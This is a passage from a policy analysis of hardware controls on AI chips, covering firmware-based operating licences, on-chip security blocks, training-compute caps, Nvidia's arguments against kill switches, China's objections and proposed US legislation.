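| Cluster limit | A restriction on linking chips together | Large systems need approval |
| Training cap | A trusted processor that counts work across many chips | A training run above the limit stops or needs a licence |

*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, suggests that governments could require new chips to prove their location securely in order to function. This would combine location checks with a shut-off, which goes well beyond the Chip Security Act.

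Other researchers think a complete shut-off is too blunt. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) points out that it would also disrupt unrelated work on the same system, and that not every threat calls for a halt. The paper instead proposes a chip that normally runs AI at full speed but can be slowed by degrees, unlike the H20, which Nvidia made permanently slower for every buyer.

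### An operating licence step by step

The most detailed account of a licence that existing chips might support comes from Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*. It would work like this:

1. The chip's owner sends the regulator the chip's identity number and whatever else the regulator asks for, such as its location and purpose.
2. If the regulator approves, it writes a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. It signs the file with a secret key.
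3. When the chip starts, it first confirms that its firmware comes from the manufacturer and is not an old version without the licence check.
4. The chip then checks the file. The identity number must be its own, the licence number must be higher than any it has used before, the allowance must make sense, and the signature must match the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.
5. If everything matches, the chip permanently records the licence number, adds the allowance to its meter and runs normally.
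6. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and refuses to compute.

The regulator shuts off a chip by declining to issue its next licence, not by sending it a command, and the chip stops when its current licence runs out. Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in a little under six days.

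The scheme does not need an internet connection, because an owner can collect the identity numbers of isolated chips, apply by email and carry the licences in by hand. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper about access to AI models, also relies on licences that a chip can check offline, and adds that an expired licence could slow the chip rather than stop it. Offline licensing largely answers the trade associations' complaint about data centres that are not connected to outside networks.

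However, offline use could let an owner save up licences and keep running a chip for months after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they grant more.

Memory also limits how short a licence can be. To stop an owner from using one licence twice, the chip needs a record that nobody can erase, and the safest place for it is a set of tiny fuses, each of which the chip can blow only once. Petrie guesses that a current chip may have tens or hundreds of spare fuses. If a chip has 100, uses one for each licence and has to last five years, each licence must cover at least 18 days. With ten fuses, each licence must cover at least six months. A regulator who discovered a diversion could therefore wait weeks or months for the chip to stop.

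Petrie estimated that a developer could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. He thought this would probably be simpler than building Nvidia's 2021 limit on cryptocurrency mining, because the chip would not have to distinguish between workloads. But miners defeated Nvidia's limit, which makes the comparison less encouraging for security. Petrie's design is also vulnerable to mistakes like Nvidia's faulty driver. If the manufacturer signed a faulty version of the firmware, any chip not yet updated to a later version could keep using it.

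### Moving the lock into the silicon

A firmware lock also gives a skilled attacker a few obvious places on the chip to attack. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip instead. Each block would control a minor but essential operation, such as addition or routing data, and allow it only with permission.

When the chip powers on, each block has an allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises use. The authoriser signs the number and returns it, and the block checks the signature and raises its allowance. Because the number is new each time, an old licence can't be reused. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic beside them, and repeat the work on each chip.

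Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need fewer than 400 million, about half a per cent of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. The blocks store only the authoriser's public key, so a thief who takes the chip apart finds no secret to copy. This is an advantage over signal timing, which fails if someone copies the chip's key.

Petrie mainly considers an attack by a secret, privately run project with a billion dollars that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips. He treats an attack by a national government that has the chips as the more ambitious case. But that case matters most for an American export control aimed at China, at least if Beijing decided to help its companies. CNAS warned that commercial chip security is not usually designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying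 Responsible AI Development* (2025) still listed protection against tampering by such attackers as an open problem.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that governments should settle for tamper-evident hardware, which shows when someone has interfered with it, like the seals used by international nuclear inspectors. This suits a treaty whose members admit inspectors, but it would do much less against smuggling, because nobody in China will let an American inspector check a smuggled chip for tampering.

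New hardware would also arrive slowly. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate protection, and Ansari cites another four years for the chips to spread widely enough. A vendor that started in January 2027 would reach that point between mid-2032 and early 2035. Chips already sold would keep working without the lock. A government could press their owners to install a firmware version of the lock, but anyone holding smuggled chips would have good reason to refuse.

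### Limits on clusters and training runs

A licence controls whether a chip may run. A cap on training is harder to enforce, because the activity of a single chip does not show how large a job it is part of. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on the makers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though it does not forbid training above that threshold. If an H100 manages 40 per cent of its top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, ten thousand of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days, and a thousand would take nearly ten months. Each chip would record only ordinary work in either case.

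A "fixed set" rule would stop buyers from combining small purchases into a large training cluster by letting each chip exchange data at full speed only with a predetermined group of others. This would be a stricter barrier than the H800's slower connections, but developers would have the same incentive DeepSeek had to find ways of training across slow links.

The other way is to combine records from several chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor that would see everything going into and out of the chip. The guarantee processors in a data centre could combine their records to prove that a model had used less than a set amount of computing, without revealing the exact figure or anything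 else about the model.

They could also enforce rules. A chip might halt a training run above a certain size unless its owner had a licence or the model passed a safety test during training. The processor could require a firmware update about every three months and block the chip if the owner did not install it. If someone broke into the enclosure, the device would erase its keys and could optionally destroy the chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses. Nobody could trigger that response remotely, because the designers would keep it separate from the guarantee processor.

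Petrie and colleagues leave open who would set the rules, from the chip's owner alone to a group of governments that had to agree. They are confident that some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security. Ansari adds that nobody has published an estimate of how much the AI chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor, which is likely to be one of the first things a vendor asks about.

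RAND proposed a cheaper method that would use the H100's existing counters for operations, data traffic and power use. Added logic would stop the chip when it reached a maximum set by a licence. Ansari considers this the weakest design against a determined user, because manufacturers built the counters for finding faults and people can access them through the firmware.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) combines these measures into a "pause button" for AI development. It recommends eventually basing the system on the guarantee processor, while working on offline licences and fixed sets in the meantime. This order seems sensible because the guarantee processor is still immature.

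Any numerical cap would become outdated, as the export limits on fast computers did. Ansari reports that the computing used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, so a cap set at twice the size of today's largest run would start to restrict developers within about half a year. Officials would then have to raise it or accept that it was stopping ordinary progress. Developers might also get more capability from the same amount of computing, which a limit on operations would not prevent. A cap that officials can change is therefore more useful than one built permanently into the chip, but whoever can change it has continuing power over every customer.

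### The summons over the H20

China objected to proposed American chip controls before any vendor had built them. When its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20 in late July 2025, the Chinese government said it was concerned by American proposals to put tracking and positioning functions in chips sold abroad, according to the Taipei Times. The Chip Security Act had been introduced two months earlier and had not passed a committee. CSIS notes that the summons came only weeks after Washington reversed its ban on selling the H20 to China.

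Nvidia's Chinese revenue was $17 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025, or 13 per cent of its sales, Reuters reported. By August 2026 its revenue from selling chips to Chinese data centres was near zero, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The US and Chinese governments had restricted those sales for other reasons, so the alleged shut-off was at most one of several causes of the decline, and nobody can say how many orders Nvidia lost because of it.

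Nvidia said the H20 had no kill switch, but China discouraged purchases anyway, so leaving the function out did not protect Nvidia's sales there. Including one would still have made things worse, because Nvidia could no longer have denied that it existed. Customers in places like the Gulf, India and Southeast Asia matter more for judging how a kill switch would affect sales, because their governments have less of a domestic chip industry to protect. How those customers would react to a real operating licence is unknown.

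### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia published "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." in English and Chinese on 5 August 2025. It asked American policymakers to drop the idea of kill switches, and the Chinese version suggests that it also meant to reassure customers in China. The company treated kill switches and backdoors as much the same thing, and said there is no such thing as a "good" secret backdoor.

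CNAS said in a 2024 report that on-chip controls need neither secret monitoring nor insecure backdoors. A backdoor depends on the user not knowing about it. Under a licence scheme, the buyer would know the terms before paying, and under the guarantee-processor design, anyone could read the code and audit the hardware. This openness is the best reply to Nvidia's post, most of which attacks hidden or unilateral controls. However, disclosing a control does not stop whoever holds it from using it against the customer.

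#### A single point of failure

Nvidia argues that good security uses several layers so that no single weakness can shut a system down, and that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". An operating licence is less vulnerable than Nvidia suggests, since it has no off command for a hacker to send. The hacker would have to block renewals until the licences ran out. Petrie suggests making each licence last for days, so that operators would have time to restore contact or deliver new licences on a storage device.

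Ten thousand security blocks make a chip hard to unlock illegally, but if they all need the same signature, they don't protect an honest owner when that signature is unavailable. Petrie acknowledges that if someone destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop permanently. If someone stole the keys, smugglers could issue themselves unlimited licences. He recommends backups in several places, separate keys for different batches of chips, and a rule that several independent parties must sign. That rule makes theft harder, but it also lets a few uncooperative signatories hold up everyone's renewals.

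Petrie would also wire the public key permanently into the chip, so that nobody could change it by accident or on purpose. But this means nobody could replace it if the matching private key were stolen. Nvidia called a hard-wired switch a permanent flaw, and on this point it is right. The manufacturer could send out a new key for the firmware version, but that version is easier to attack.

#### Harm to bystanders

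Nvidia's post begins by listing uses of its processors, including hospital scanners, air-traffic radar, self-driving cars and casino machines. If a scanner's chip needed a licence to run, a failed licence server could stop the scanner. But CNAS wanted these controls mainly on specialised data-centre chips, so most of the equipment on Nvidia's list would not have them. Some of the risk remains because hospitals and traffic authorities rent computing from data centres. Petrie and colleagues include "irrevocably allowed workloads", meaning uses that no authority could later block, among their possible rules. Small clusters might also run without a licence.

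Nvidia also says that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them, and points to the industry's quick repair of Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors. CNAS used the same concern about vulnerabilities to argue for its security module. A chip that runs only on up-to-date firmware would force its owner to install repairs, which could make data centres safer if the updates were trustworthy.

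#### The user's consent

Nvidia objects to controls that act "without user knowledge and consent", and compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. An operating licence would meet part of this objection, because users would know about it. But they would consent only by buying the chip, and could not withdraw that consent later.

Customers already accept some hardware that limits them. In a later paper, CNAS (2024) cited Apple's Secure Enclave, a security module in iPhones and MacBooks that lets only legitimate operating systems run. This helps deter theft, which benefits most owners. Intel's laptop lock went further, and customers paid for that too. These cases suggest that people mind a restriction less when it protects them. An export licence protects the American government's interests, and a law-abiding data centre in Jakarta would gain little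 from it except perhaps permission to buy the chip.

That permission could be very valuable to a customer who would otherwise get nothing. But Nvidia cannot treat consent as an absolute principle, since it imposed the mining limit on its own customers and now requires some foreign cloud companies to run its tracking software. Nvidia can fairly reply that neither measure lets it turn a chip off. When it introduced the tracking software, it said its processors had no remote shut-off, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

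#### The Clipper and phone comparisons

As with location checks, the Clipper comparison is technically weak, because a licence check does not read communications and its design can be public. Petrie also aims to prevent the security blocks from leaking data. Nvidia's post says researchers found flaws that could have let malicious parties tamper with Clipper's software, but the flaw Matt Blaze found let users evade government access. The equivalent for an operating licence would be a flaw that let smugglers run chips without one.

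The comparison is more useful as a warning about trust. The random-number generator that the NSA reportedly weakened was a published international standard, so publication does not guarantee that a design is sound. Petrie's main design relies on random numbers, and he concedes that such generators are hard to verify. He would include some blocks that don't use random numbers, and have auditors take apart a sample of finished chips to check that the factory built what the designers published. Few foreign customers could do this themselves, so most would have to rely on someone else's audit.

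Nvidia is on firmer ground in rejecting the comparison with phones, because a smuggler would turn off any lock that the user controlled.

#### Foreign trust

Nvidia says that kill switches would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". CNAS argued in effect that existing controls were already damaging that trust, because broad restrictions encourage other countries to build supply chains without American companies. In its view, a licence could let Nvidia sell to customers it would otherwise have to refuse.

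That offer has probably lost much of its value in China. Beijing objected to a shut-off switch that the H20 did not have, so it seems unlikely to welcome a real one in a better chip. When Huang said that China would not accept degraded chips, he meant slower ones, but a government may object more to a chip that needs Washington's permission every week.

Elsewhere the offer is more plausible, but Nvidia's objection is also strongest there. A country that runs its hospitals, banks and ministries on licensed chips gives the licensor leverage over it in unrelated disputes, such as those over tariffs or troops. The concern about American control of the F-35 applies much better to an operating licence than to location checks. Good engineering would not remove it, because the licence would be working as designed. The only real remedy is to share control, for example by requiring several governments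 to sign. Washington would then lose the power to cut off a buyer on its own, which an export control needs. Proponents who want a licence for treaties can accept that loss more easily than those who want to stop smuggling.

### AMD, Intel, Google and the White House accord

Unlike Nvidia, neither AMD nor Intel appears to have taken a position on operating licences. CNAS listed both companies, along with Apple and Nvidia, among those whose chips already had many of the features that on-chip controls would need.

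Google does not appear to have taken a public position either, but it uses related technology on its own chips. CNAS says the company remotely verifies that chips in its data centres have not been compromised. Two people told Reuters that its parent, Alphabet, also tracks the location of its AI chips to guard against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Google owns and operates those chips, so no customer has to trust an outsider. This shows that tracking can work inside one company, but it is little evidence of whether Google would accept a licence that a government could withhold.

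Nvidia and Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, along with Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments by the companies to supervise themselves through internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The reported terms do not commit Nvidia to build a shut-off, a licence check or a compute cap into any chip. AMD and Intel did not sign the accord.

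### Foster's licensing bill

According to Infobae, Representative Bill Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor and make each chip verify its licence before connecting. In May 2025 he told Reuters he wanted regulators to write rules for tracking chips and for preventing unlicensed ones from starting. The Chip Security Act included only the tracking proposal.

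Foster's bill could catch diversion after the sale only if licences expired and the regulator could learn that a chip had moved before renewing its licence. A chip with a permanent licence, issued before export and checked only at start-up, would still start if it were moved from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen. The location checks in the Chip Security Act could show the regulator that a chip had moved, so the two measures would work better together.

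The bill would also have to specify who signs the licences. Petrie thinks vendors should not, because they would be reluctant to refuse paying customers, though he would let them distribute the licences from their existing servers. That leaves BIS, which is already short of staff. Weekly renewals for millions of processors would have to be almost entirely automatic, and an automatic system would tend to renew a smuggler's licence unless someone had flagged the chip.

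Commerce might be able to require a milder version without Foster's proposal, because the March 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would let it require stronger mechanisms after its study. CSIS said the earlier bill prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. A licence that lapsed only after notice and a chance to appeal might satisfy that condition, though a smuggler could keep using the chip during the appeal.
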